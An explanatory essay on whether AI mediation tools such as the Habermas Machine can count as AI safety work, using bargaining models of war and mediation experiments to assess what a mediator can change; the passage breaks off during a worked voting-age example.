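# AI mediation and common-ground finding as a means of preventing catastrophic human conflict

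## Why tools for human agreement are counted as AI safety work

AI mediation uses artificial intelligence to help people who disagree find terms they can all accept. The software is usually a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to process and produce language. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that every member of a divided group might endorse, while other systems run dialogues among hundreds of people or advise negotiators. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that works to prevent accidents and disasters from AI, consider such tools part of their field. They reason that a war between major powers could be a catastrophe in itself and would also make dangerous uses of AI more likely. Whether they are right depends on whether settling arguments in small groups can lead, through a series of further steps, to preventing a war.

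### Mediation and diplomacy

In mediation, a third party helps disputants reach an agreement but cannot impose one. A mediator can help two quarreling roommates write a rule about keeping quiet after eleven, but cannot order them to follow it as a landlord could. In caucus mediation, the mediator hears each party privately and then proposes something that all might accept. For example, a divorce mediator may ask each spouse alone what the house is worth to them, then show both the same draft. Mediators look for common ground, meaning propositions that people on different sides accept as a basis for moving forward, even if they still disagree. Two villages that both claim a well, for instance, may agree that nobody should pollute it.

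Track 1 diplomacy consists of official talks between governments or armed parties, such as the 1963 negotiations in which American and Soviet officials agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow. Track 2 consists of unofficial talks among private citizens, such as the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. Catastrophic conflict is violence between states or factions on a scale that threatens a large part of humanity, such as a nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

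### Systemic safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides research on the safety of machine learning (ML), the technique behind modern AI, into four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual events, monitoring means spotting hazards, and alignment means steering a system toward the right goals. The fourth area, systemic safety, deals with the setting in which people use the system. An ML system is more likely to fail, or to be used for harm, if the institutions and software around it are insecure or in turmoil. The paper gives the example of nuclear weapons, a reliable technology that misunderstanding and political turbulence made very unsafe during the Cold War.

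Researchers in this area apply ML to the setting in which AI systems are used. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) discusses two such uses in detail: defending computers against attack, and helping political leaders and military commanders forecast events and notice what they have overlooked. The paper mentions cooperation in only one sentence, as a use of ML that "may emerge as a research area".

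A year later, cooperative AI had its own entry in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which lists twelve research problems. The paper puts it under systemic safety, next to cyberdefense and "epistemics", its word for the quality of leaders' beliefs and judgment. The website ML Safety has the same three entries. Other agendas group these problems differently. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) treats systemic safety mostly as secure software, and lists stabilizing international relations as a separate problem.

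Hendrycks and Mazeika also explain why such indirect work belongs in the field at all. They write the risk from a given hazard as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability,

where the multiplication sign stands only for interaction. The owners of a chemical plant can switch to milder chemicals, build far from towns, or give the workers protective clothing. Robustness research lowers vulnerability to AI hazards, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard in the model; systemic work can lower all three. The authors add that it is a mistake to demand a straight line from each piece of research to a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems have diffuse causes, among them competitive pressure and poor judgment at the top.

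Because of this argument, tools for settling human disputes can count as AI safety work, with a lower burden of proof but not without one. In a questionnaire for researchers, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for a future scenario in which the work could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life, and whether the approach depends strongly on human reliability. A mediation tool does badly on the second question, since it works only if the disputants choose to use it and then keep their word.

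### Where human conflict enters the agendas

War between humans appears in these texts, though mostly under headings other than cooperation. The fullest discussion is in a list of open problems that Hendrycks co-wrote in 2022 for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. According to its entry on cyberdefense, automated attacks on power grids and other infrastructure could cause political turbulence and great-power conflict. Such conflict would give governments a reason to "search the darkest corners of technology" for devastating weapons, including AI weapons. The entry on epistemics cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as a case in which leaders had to decide very fast, with passions high and little foresight.

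The entry on cooperative AI is mainly about AIs that deal with humans and with other AIs. Its central argument is that a group of cooperative AIs could restrain a single power-seeking AI if the group is stronger. Ten shorter motivations follow, and only the last states that cooperation makes conflict less likely and the world less turbulent. Hendrycks and Mazeika give that point more emphasis by opening their own case for the area with the same sentence. Both texts propose AI agents that help strangers and return favors, along with coordination and reputation systems, but neither proposes a mediator between humans. When Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss how to counter the weaponization of AI, they say that cyberdefense and better epistemics make conflict less likely, but they say only that cooperative AI could partly help to rein in weaponized AIs. The single sentence from 2021 describes a mediation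 tool better than the full entry that followed it.

The ratings in the forum list do not carry over to these tools for the same reason. Hendrycks rates cooperative AI highest for importance, above cyberdefense and epistemics, and lowest for tractability. It rates high on importance because it is the part of systemic safety most directly aimed at AI risk, and low on tractability because it is hard to study many AI agents acting over long sequences of decisions. Neither reason applies much to a program that helps two human negotiators.

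Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give humans much more attention in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They define the field as AI research that helps individuals, both human and machine, improve their joint welfare, and they include tools for human cooperation such as machine translation. (In their paper, "common ground" means only the shared background, such as a vocabulary, that one party needs to interpret the other's message.) They also suggest that AI could act as a "trustworthy mediator" where interests partly conflict and each side has reason to mislead the other. This suggestion takes up half a sentence in a passage on designing rules that reward honesty.

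To show the stakes of cooperative AI, Dafoe and colleagues name global problems that include avoiding nuclear war, though they caution that such problems will not be the field's immediate focus. The closest historical precedent they give is the Moscow–Washington hotline, which the two governments installed after a crisis in which diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process. They propose adding cooperative AI to a list of research aims that already includes safety, rather than treating it as a branch of safety. They describe alignment as a "vertical" problem between a person and the machine that serves them, and cooperation as a "horizontal" problem among parties who all count. Hendrycks and Mazeika are the ones who classify cooperative AI as safety work.

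These authors raise objections to their own program, and some apply more strongly to tools for human agreement than to AI agents. The forum list includes the criticisms that cooperation is too close to collusion and that it ties the world more tightly together, so that failures spread faster. Hendrycks responds to the first criticism that cooperation does well with openness, while collusion often needs secrecy. That response fits human mediation poorly, because parties confide in a mediator in caucus on her promise not to pass on what they say. Dafoe and colleagues add that people who cooperate better may do so at the expense of outsiders, as when greater cohesion in one country endangers its rivals. A tool that helped a government's factions agree on an invasion would count as a success on most measures of agreement.

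### Five links from a tool to a lower risk

The full argument that mediation tools make the world safer has five steps, and each needs a different kind of evidence. None of these texts sets out all five, so the argument has to be pieced together from them.

1. The tool yields agreement. Researchers can test this with a randomized experiment that compares the tool with a human mediator and with no mediator at all. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, ran one of this design. The AI was significantly better than the humans at reducing negative emotion. Its advantage in helping disputants find joint gains was only marginally significant, and the human mediators were novices, so nobody can infer from it how the AI would fare against a professional. Some studies test an earlier stage. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports two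 comparisons of an AI and a human in preparing people for a roommate conflict, before the parties meet, and good preparation is not yet an agreement.

2. The agreement changes what participants want or know. People sign things out of politeness or fatigue. To rule that out, an experimenter has to ask for private views before and after, ask again some weeks later, and do the same with a group that merely talked. Better still is a situation in which breaking the agreement pays, to see who keeps it.

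3. The change reaches those who decide on force. Laboratory experiments are of little use here. The evidence is documentary: who attended, whom they reported to, whether wording from a track 2 meeting turned up in an official draft. Very few people may matter. In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a profile from an organization that gives career advice, the author notes that in several Cold War close calls the decision on nuclear war seems to have come down to individuals under stress and short of time. The decision aids that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2021 were for people in that position. A dialogue among thousands of citizens starts a long way from them.

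4. Their choices make war less likely. Historians and political scientists can compare disputes that had mediation with similar disputes that did not, as long as they allow for the way mediators pick their cases. For great-power war there are too few cases. 80,000 Hours counts about two such wars per century over the past 500 years, or roughly a 2% chance each year. At that constant rate, 80 years without one would still happen about 20% of the time, so even the long peace since 1945 cannot show that the risk has fallen. Any test of an AI tool will have to use civil wars, ceasefires and lesser crises, and then someone must argue upward from those.

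5. Less war means less catastrophic risk. Nobody can run this as an experiment either. What remains is the history of arms races and the estimates of forecasters.

Each link may hold only some of the time, and all of them must hold for the tool to lower the risk. If each link held half the time, independently of the others, about 3 in 100 uses of the tool would lower the risk. (One half is an invented figure, used to show the arithmetic.) A defender of the tools can answer that 3 in 100 is worthwhile when the stakes are this high, or that a head of government who consults an AI adviser in person skips the hardest part of the chain. Both answers are reasonable, but they are claims about how people will use the tools, and success in a roommate dispute is not evidence for them.

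Wars can also start in ways that bypass the chain. On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error. Soviet commanders sent fighters to intercept it, and the Americans sent up nuclear-armed fighters to protect it. The two governments had plenty to negotiate that week, but this incident called for a fast and believable explanation of the kind a hotline can carry, which a well-drafted compromise could not provide.

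### Whether a world war would be an existential risk

Much of the AI safety field is concerned mainly with existential risk, which Hendrycks and Mazeika define as risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. A war could kill hundreds of millions of people without doing that. The forum list that Hendrycks co-wrote records, without endorsing, the objection to cyberdefense that if nuclear weapons don't pose much of an existential risk, a third world war is unlikely to pose a large one. The estimates in the 80,000 Hours profile partly support this objection. The profile puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, but the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. The top of that range is forty times the bottom, which suggests there is little evidence to base it on.

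The usual reply is that rivalry between countries can do harm without a world war. 80,000 Hours calls international tension an existential risk factor, meaning it makes several other dangers worse. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases from research facilities killed dozens of people. Tense relations could also lead governments to neglect safety in order to develop AI faster, and Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* raises this worry about the current competition over AI.

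Dafoe and colleagues raise a complication I can't avoid, which is that leaders with nuclear weapons have also been much more careful with each other.

Weapons that grew out of rivalry may therefore have prevented the war that rivalry threatened. The strength of the reply depends on whether AI weapons would deter war in the same way. They may not if, as Hendrycks and Mazeika expect, they are easy to copy and steal.

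If the reply holds, a mediation tool would have to ease the race between great powers to do much for AI safety by this route. Helping them to accept mutual limits on a weapon could do a good deal even when no war was near, whereas helping to end a border war would do little if the race continued. Work on such tools would also face strong competition for money and talent. 80,000 Hours points out that thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on preventing war, and that work aimed directly at the risks from AI, biological weapons or nuclear weapons may do more good.

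## What the theory of war says a mediator can change

Whether a mediator can prevent a war depends on why the two sides would fight. A program that searches for trades and drafts well could help a great deal if the cause is that nobody has found terms that suit them both, but better wording will not help if the cause is that one side will soon be strong enough to break any promise it makes today. Political scientists have used small mathematical models to work out fairly exactly what a mediator could change in each case.

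### The bargaining range

Most of this work starts from a question that Fearon posed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Why do two governments fight when both know beforehand that war is destructive? They could have agreed at the start on whatever division of land or power the war ends with, and kept what the fighting destroyed.

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, in the same units as the territory. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share above p − a to war, and B prefers peace as long as A's share stays below p + b. The settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, known as the bargaining range, are therefore those that give A a share between

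p − a and p + b.

The range is a + b wide, so it exists whenever war has any cost. With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and A's share can lie between 0.5 and 0.7. The costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a government that cares intensely about the territory has a low cost even if it expects heavy casualties.

To explain a war, a historian has to say why the two governments missed a deal that both preferred to fighting. Scholars had often explained wars by saying that both governments wanted them, but in the model a government can prefer war to the status quo and still prefer a deal to war. Suppose A holds only 0.3 of the territory today and war is worth 0.5 to it. A would rather fight than leave things as they are, but it would rather get 0.6 without a war, and B would rather concede 0.6 than fight.

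Fearon needs three assumptions to show that the range exists. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake, though he thinks Hitler may have been an exception. The disputed good must be divisible into shares of any size.

A mediator can help when settlements that both sides prefer to war exist but are hard to find. Real disputes involve many issues, such as a port, a river, prisoners and the wording of an apology, and the two sides rank them differently. Software could compare thousands of packages and look for trades in which each side gives up what it values less. An LLM could then draft the agreement in language that neither government finds humiliating. But rational governments already have good reason to look for such packages themselves, so when they fail to reach a deal, the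 obstacle is usually something else.

### What B has reason to hide

One obstacle is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to misstate. Suppose p is still 0.6 and A's cost is still 0.1, but B's cost of war is either 0.1 or 0.3, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B accepts it or fights.

If A demands 0.7, B accepts whatever its cost. If A demands 0.9, a high-cost B accepts, because fighting would leave it with only 0.1 anyway, while a low-cost B fights. Suppose A thinks that B's cost is high with probability 0.6. Then demanding 0.9 is worth

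0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

to A, since a war is worth 0.5 to it. That beats the safe 0.7, so A demands 0.9 and accepts a 40% risk of war. A is not being reckless or misreading anything. Whenever it thinks a high cost more likely than not, the bigger demand pays.

A learns nothing when B states its cost, because both kinds of B will claim a low one. A high-cost B that passes for a low-cost B faces a demand of 0.7 and keeps 0.3 instead of 0.1. Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St. Petersburg. Governments can make their words more believable by taking costly steps, such as mobilizing troops, but those steps can themselves bring on the war.

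During the same crisis, Britain proposed a mediation conference. The German chancellor pretended to go along with it because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, Fearon suggests, the British foreign secretary may not have seen until late in the crisis that Germany needed a stronger warning.

If a mediator privately asks B for its cost and will use the answer to shape A's demand, a high-cost B has the same reason to lie to her as to A. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) proved that, in a wide class of negotiations, a mediator cannot bring about any outcome that the two sides could not have reached by talking directly. This holds as long as either side can always choose to fight and the two sides are her only source about each other's costs or resolve. It doesn't matter whether she is biased, how many trips she makes between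 the capitals, or how much of what she hears she passes on.

This is a problem for a common idea of AI mediation, in which each government tells its real limits to a machine that can't leak them. Encryption would protect B from leaks, but B would still lie because of how the machine will use a truthful answer. Letting the machine read B's internal files doesn't help either if B chooses which files it reads.

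Fey and Ramsay allow one exception, a mediator with her own source of information. In 1990, during a crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates showed both governments results from US intelligence and war games which indicated that neither would gain from a war. In the example, a mediator who knew B's cost and whom A believed could eliminate the risk of war, because A would demand 0.7 or 0.9 depending on that cost, and B would accept. A's expected share would rise from 0.74 to 0.82. B would end up with the same 0.3 or 0.1 with or without the mediator, so it has no reason to help her learn its cost.

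An AI might become such a source by drawing estimates from satellite images, trade figures and leaders' past behavior. It would have to provide information the disputants don't already have, which is why Fey and Ramsay exclude news reports and websites. They also doubt that any outsider can learn a government's resolve or ideological commitment unless the government chooses to reveal it. If software could ever estimate these, A would presumably run it directly and not need the mediator.

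Their reanalysis of a large set of interstate disputes fits the theory. Mediators who only carried information, and had no independent source of it, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

### Whose warning A believes

Even a well-informed mediator has to be believable. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell the Argentine president, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milošević gave way.

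*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002) attributes the difference to the mediators' sympathies. Russia was known to favor Serbia, so Milošević could believe its warning. The United States leaned toward Britain, so it would have given Galtieri the same warning whether or not it was true. These two cases can only illustrate the idea, since NATO had already been bombing Serbia for weeks, but the logic also holds in Kydd's formal model.

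His mediator has imperfect evidence about B's cost. Suppose in the example that it is right 80% of the time. If she reports it honestly and A believes her, A demands 0.9 when she says "high" and 0.7 when she says "low". War then happens only if B's cost is low and her evidence wrongly indicates that it is high. This lowers the probability of war from 40% to 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%.

Now suppose the mediator cares only about preventing war. When her evidence points to a high cost, an honest report leads A to demand 0.9, with a one in seven chance of war. If she lies and says "low", A demands 0.7 and there is no war, so she will always say "low". A knows this and ignores her, and the risk of war returns to 40%. A will believe her only if honesty is in her own interest, which it can be if she also wants A to get a large share. Kydd finds that her bias toward A must fall between a lower and an upper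 limit. If she wants A's gains more than A does, she will push A to demand too much.

In Kydd's model, B accepts a mediator who favors A if others would take a refusal as a sign that B has something to hide. This depends on social expectations, and Kydd notes that B would refuse if people took refusal as a sign of strength.

A believable mediator can also make war more likely. Suppose A puts the probability of a high cost at only 0.4. Without a mediator, A demands 0.7, and there is no risk of war. With the same 80% reliable mediator, A demands 0.9 whenever she says "high", and the risk of war rises to 12%. Kydd expects such cases to be rare, because a side that is ready to make large concessions seldom needs a mediator.

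The result about peace-loving mediators matters for AI because developers would naturally build a mediation system to prevent violence and say so publicly, which would give governments grounds to discount every warning it gave. One remedy is to give each government its own adviser, which serves that government's interests, instead of a shared mediator. Another is a system that reports its estimate whatever the consequences, with code and training that both sides can inspect. Fey and Ramsay note that governments can believe an informed mediator who doesn't care who gains or whether war breaks out. Few people would want a human mediator like that, but a forecasting program could come close. It would help only if the governments could verify that nobody had tampered with it, which nobody can yet do reliably for a large neural network.

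A mediator can also be believable without being biased. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) finds that a mediator trying to build trust between the parties is ineffective if it is biased toward one side or cares only about cooperation. In a single round, a mediator with a moderate position on the issue can succeed, and wanting to keep a reputation for honesty can also help. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* (Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues) argues that democratic governments make more credible mediators because their press is more likely to expose deception. An AI used in thousands of disputes, or at least its owner, would have a long record to protect. But that record would make the AI more believable only if it were public, and mediation is usually confidential.

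Even if a mediator made war less likely in these ways, no one could point to a particular war it had prevented. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war follows in a given case is close to random. A tool that cut the risk of war from 40% to 8% would be a great success, but most of the disputes where it was used would not have led to war anyway.

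### A mediator who keeps secrets

A confidential mediator has better prospects when the hidden information is each side's strength. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) study two states that each know whether they are strong or weak but not which the other is. The mediator has no information of her own, no money and no army. She hears each side in private, then either proposes a division or quits.

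An example calculated here from their formulas shows how the mediator can still help. Suppose war destroys 30% of the territory. A strong state wins all the remaining territory when it fights a weak one, while equally matched states each expect half of it. Each state has a 50% chance of being strong. A strong state therefore expects 0.7 of the original territory from fighting a weak opponent and 0.35 from fighting a strong one. That averages 0.525, so it rejects an even split.

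Suppose first that the two states tell each other directly how strong they are. Two weak states split the territory evenly, and a strong state gets 0.7 of it against a weak one, so every weak state is tempted to call itself strong. The only deterrent is the risk of war when both sides claim strength. In this example, 80% of such pairs have to fight for the deterrent to work. Since both states are strong a quarter of the time, the overall risk of war is 20%.

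The mediator does better when her proposals don't always reveal the opponent's strength. When one state is strong and the other weak, she proposes an even split in 37.5% of cases and 0.7 to 0.3 in the rest. When both are strong, she proposes an even split half the time and otherwise walks away, and they fight. A strong state offered an even split therefore can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The probability that the opponent is weak is three in seven, which makes fighting worth exactly 0.5, the same as the offer, so the state may as well accept.

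This also makes honesty more attractive to a weak state, which now sometimes gets half even against a strong opponent. A smaller threat is enough to deter lying, and the overall risk of war falls to 12.5%. Hörner and colleagues prove that, in their model in general, an arbitrator who could enforce her rulings would do no better.

Their result is consistent with Fey and Ramsay's, because the two models differ in what states hide. A strong state expects more from war if its opponent is weak, so a mediator can keep it from attacking by leaving it unsure of the opponent's strength. If the opponent hides only how much a war would hurt it, that information doesn't affect what the strong state can win by fighting, and the mediator gains nothing by leaving the strong state in doubt. In real disputes, governments hide both their strength and how much a war would hurt them.

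The other demanding assumption is that the mediator will actually quit. In the example, she gives up on half of the pairs of strong states, although both states in each pair would have accepted an even split. If she kept trying, weak states would learn that they can safely claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues argue that practicing mediators see the value of being able to quit, but concede that mediation may be no better than direct talks if mediators can't commit to quitting.

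A program is well suited to this part of the job because it can follow a published rule, including the rule to stop, whereas a human mediator who sees a deal within reach would find it very hard to leave. But the program's owners could always restart it, and the disputants could turn to another mediator. A foreign ministry would also be unlikely to approve software that lets an avoidable war begin in order to give future disputants a reason to be honest.

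Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested the scheme with a computer mediator in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020). Pairs of subjects divided a resource, either after sending each other messages or through a computer that followed the best rule from the theory. The researchers told everyone the rule. People were significantly more honest with the computer, and in particular more willing to admit weakness, but peace was no more frequent.

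One reason is that the scheme has no margin for error. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, a strong player who hears "even split" faces a weak opponent slightly more often than three times in seven. Fighting is then worth slightly more than the even split, so the player does best to refuse. Casella and colleagues also found that many of the players' departures from the ideal strategy barely reduced their own earnings, but together caused a good deal of conflict. Governments with expert staff might play the game better than laboratory subjects. A designer could also propose fewer even splits, so that strong states clearly prefer to accept them, but this would raise the planned risk of war. The only other experiment on such a scheme that Casella and colleagues know of, by Blume and colleagues in 2019, had a somewhat better result. Only one side had private information, and the scheme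 garbled that side's messages before passing them on. People were more truthful than in direct talks and earned moderately more, though less than the theory allows.

Confidential conversation may be more valuable when the parties don't yet know what a settlement is worth to them. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who meets each party in private, helps it work this out step by step, and proposes terms along the way. In the model, this always allows the parties to reach an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation cannot guarantee. An LLM could plausibly conduct such interviews patiently and at any hour, but the parties would have to trust whoever runs it, which is a concern among working mediators.

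### Promises that one side will later want to break

Governments sometimes fight even when neither is hiding anything from the other. This can happen because of a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

Take two periods, with the territory worth 1 in each. A is weak now, with a 0.3 chance of winning a war, but in the second period its chance will be 0.9. A war costs each side 0.1, and whoever wins in the first period keeps the territory for both. If B fights now, it wins with probability 0.7, and it expects

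2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3.

If B keeps the peace, A can offer it at most everything in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, A can get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and B can get at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to B, and B attacks.

Both sides would prefer some deals to war. If B kept 0.7 of the territory in each period, it would get 1.4 in total, and A would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it can expect from a war now. A would accept this deal now, but once it is strong it will want 0.8 instead of 0.3, and B knows this. A mediator could not help by explaining each side's position to the other, because they already understand each other.

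Fearon's own version runs over endless periods. B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state puts on the next period compared with this one. For patient states δ is close to 1, so the right-hand side is tiny, and even a very costly war may not deter B. What B fears is the peace it would have to accept later, more than a later attack.

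German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power in this way, though Fearon thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war and did not cause the war by itself. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

Large advantages from striking first create a similar problem. In the earlier example, where p = 0.6, if A's chance rises to 0.75 when it attacks first and falls to 0.45 when B does, A needs a share of at least 0.65 to hold back, while B will hold back only if A takes no more than 0.55. No division satisfies both, although both would prefer many divisions to war if each could trust the other not to attack. Fearon doubts that this problem alone often causes war. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly narrow the bargaining range and so make the other problems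 harder to solve.

Governments can sometimes get around a commitment problem by changing the future balance of power. Suppose A agrees to limit its armament so that it would win a war in the second period only half the time. Even if A then demands 0.6, the most B would concede, B keeps 0.4. If A also lets B have everything in the first period, peace is worth 1.4 to B, and B has no reason to attack. A gets 0.6, more than the 0.5 it would get if B attacked, so A has good reason to limit itself. Fearon points to a similar practice in older diplomacy, when states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains.

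An AI could help here by monitoring the treaty. B has to know that A is keeping to the limit, and it has to discover any cheating early, because once A's chance has reached 0.9 it is too late. Software that sifts satellite images, shipping records and electricity use could shorten the delay. AI could also make inspections easier to accept. Inspectors who see A's bases learn where to aim, but a program running inside a base could report only whether A is within the limit. The treaty also needs to define a breach precisely, because a vague definition would let A keep building while it argues about whether it has broken the treaty.

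However, the monitor can only report. B must be willing and able to act on the report, or a third country must guarantee the treaty, and how well such guarantees have worked is a historical question. The design also assumes that both governments trust the software and that the weapons leave traces. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes to the race for superintelligent AI and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of preemptive war. A state that fears a permanent disadvantage is in B's position, and its rival's progress may consist of computer code, which is much harder to detect from above than a missile silo.

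### Indivisible goods, leaders who gain, and misjudgment

Some things seem impossible to divide, such as a holy site or a throne. Fearon accepts that disputes over them could cause a war between rational states but doubts that they often do, because the states can usually add money or other issues to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. According to him, Mafia bosses have avoided wars between families by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The obstacle is more often domestic politics, which can rule such solutions out. In 1870, for example, nobody could have proposed that two princes take turns as king of Spain.

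Powell (2006) argues that indivisible goods are a case of the commitment problem. With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1, both sides would rather draw lots for the holy site, with a 60% chance for A, than fight over it. But if B loses the draw it has nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.3 to it, so it has reason to fight rather than accept the result. An AI could help by finding something else to add to the deal, or wording that lets both sides claim the site, but it could not make the loser of a lottery respect the result.

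Leaders may also gain from a war that harms their people. Fearon calls this very important in practice but leaves it out of his model. Suppose war would help A's president stay in office, and he values that at 0.25. Fighting is then worth 0.75 to him instead of 0.5. B will concede no more than 0.7, so there is no bargaining range left, although A's citizens would accept 0.6. A mediator might offer the president something for himself, such as immunity or a safe retirement. Otherwise the conflict of interest is between him and his citizens, and he can decline to use a mediation tool.

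Misjudgment closes the range in much the same way. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts it at 0.5, A will accept no less than 0.65, B will concede no more than 0.6, and they will fight. This happens whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the combined cost of war.

Some disagreements of this kind come from secrets. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not tell the Russians this, because they would not have believed it, and explaining its war plan would have ruined the plan. A machine that studied both armies in confidence and told each government only the odds would in theory solve this problem, but only if both armies gave it accurate data, and each would be tempted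 not to.

Other disagreements come from wishful thinking or from the difficulty of predicting a war. Fearon suspects that the difficulty of prediction may matter more than secrets. If secrets were the main cause, leaders who met unexpected firmness should sometimes have concluded that they were less likely to win than they had thought, and he knows of no clear instance of this. These disagreements are the most hopeful case for software, because analyzing facts that both governments already have could bring their estimates closer together without either revealing anything. But the tool for this is a forecaster or a joint war game, which is closer to the decision aids that some AI safety researchers have proposed than to a mediator.

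### Deals that have to pass at home

All these models treat a state as a single person, but a negotiator also has to persuade a parliament, an army or a party to accept the deal. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this in 1988 as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and each also bargains with the people at home who can block the result. An agreement needs terms that both home audiences will accept.

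In the first example, the leaders could settle on any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7. If A's parliament will ratify nothing below 0.65 and B's will ratify nothing above 0.58, no deal is possible, even though both leaders want one. Putnam also noticed that a difficult parliament can be an advantage, since a negotiator can ask for more by saying that her parliament would reject anything less. She therefore has a reason to exaggerate how difficult it is, and the other side must again guess at private information.

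Systems like the Habermas Machine are better suited to this part of the problem than to any other, because a coalition or a rebel movement is a divided group. If such a tool moved B's parliament from 0.58 to 0.66, it would make a deal possible without changing the relationship between the two states. It could also make a deal harder to reach, because a faction united around a hard line leaves its negotiator less room to compromise.

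### What people have built and what they have only proposed

Most of the working systems help people agree on wording, like the Habermas Machine, or find trades, like the mediator that Hale and Gratch tested. These systems are meant for people who have not found a good agreement, while Fearon's two main causes of war apply to governments that may already know what a good agreement would look like.

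A computer handled private information confidentially in the experiment by Casella and colleagues, but it applied a fixed rule to one-word messages and did not use an LLM. A go-between that holds the secrets of real governments and the treaty monitor that reveals only whether a state has kept to its limit are still proposals. Both Kydd, and Hörner and colleagues, wrote about human or state mediators, and applying their results to AI means assuming that governments would respond to a machine in the same way.

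Governments have started to use AI in foreign policy before such questions are settled. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened nearly 80,000 records of research papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI for this kind of work. They recommend testing AI on small, well-defined tasks and having people combine the results. Examples would be counting vehicles in a satellite image or checking whether a draft treaty clearly defines a breach. AI's ability to judge whether the other side is bluffing would be much harder to test, because governments rarely reveal whether they were bluffing, even afterwards.

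## The Habermas Machine experiments

Google DeepMind researchers tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom on domestic policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. They compared it with human mediators and asked participants for their views before and after mediation, so the tests show fairly well what the software can do in a small group with little at stake.

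The machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German political theorist who held that people reach mutual understanding by giving one another reasons. Its users don't talk to one another, though, because it works by caucus mediation.

### How the machine arrives at a statement

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the following procedure on groups of up to five people.

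1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on the question, with reasons.
2. An LLM called the generative model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second LLM, the personalized reward model, compares each draft with each member's opinion and predicts how much that member would agree with it. Its predictions give every member a ranking of the drafts.
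4. The program treats these predicted rankings as ballots and holds a simulated election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves, and the draft that does best becomes the group's first statement.
5. Each member writes a critique of that statement. The machine drafts revised statements in the light of the critiques, runs its election again, and the members rank the results.
6. The members choose between the first statement and the best revised one.

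The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper by several of the same researchers.

Both models started as copies of an LLM that had been trained only to continue text. The researchers made the generative model by training one copy further on group statements that participants had rated highly, and the reward model by training the other on participants' rankings.

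### A small election

Suppose that Ana wants to lower the voting age to 16, Ben wants to keep it at 18, and Cara is in favor of the change but cautious. The generative model drafts three statements:

- X: Sixteen-year-olds should vote in every election.
- Y: The voting age should stay at 18, and schools should teach more about politics.
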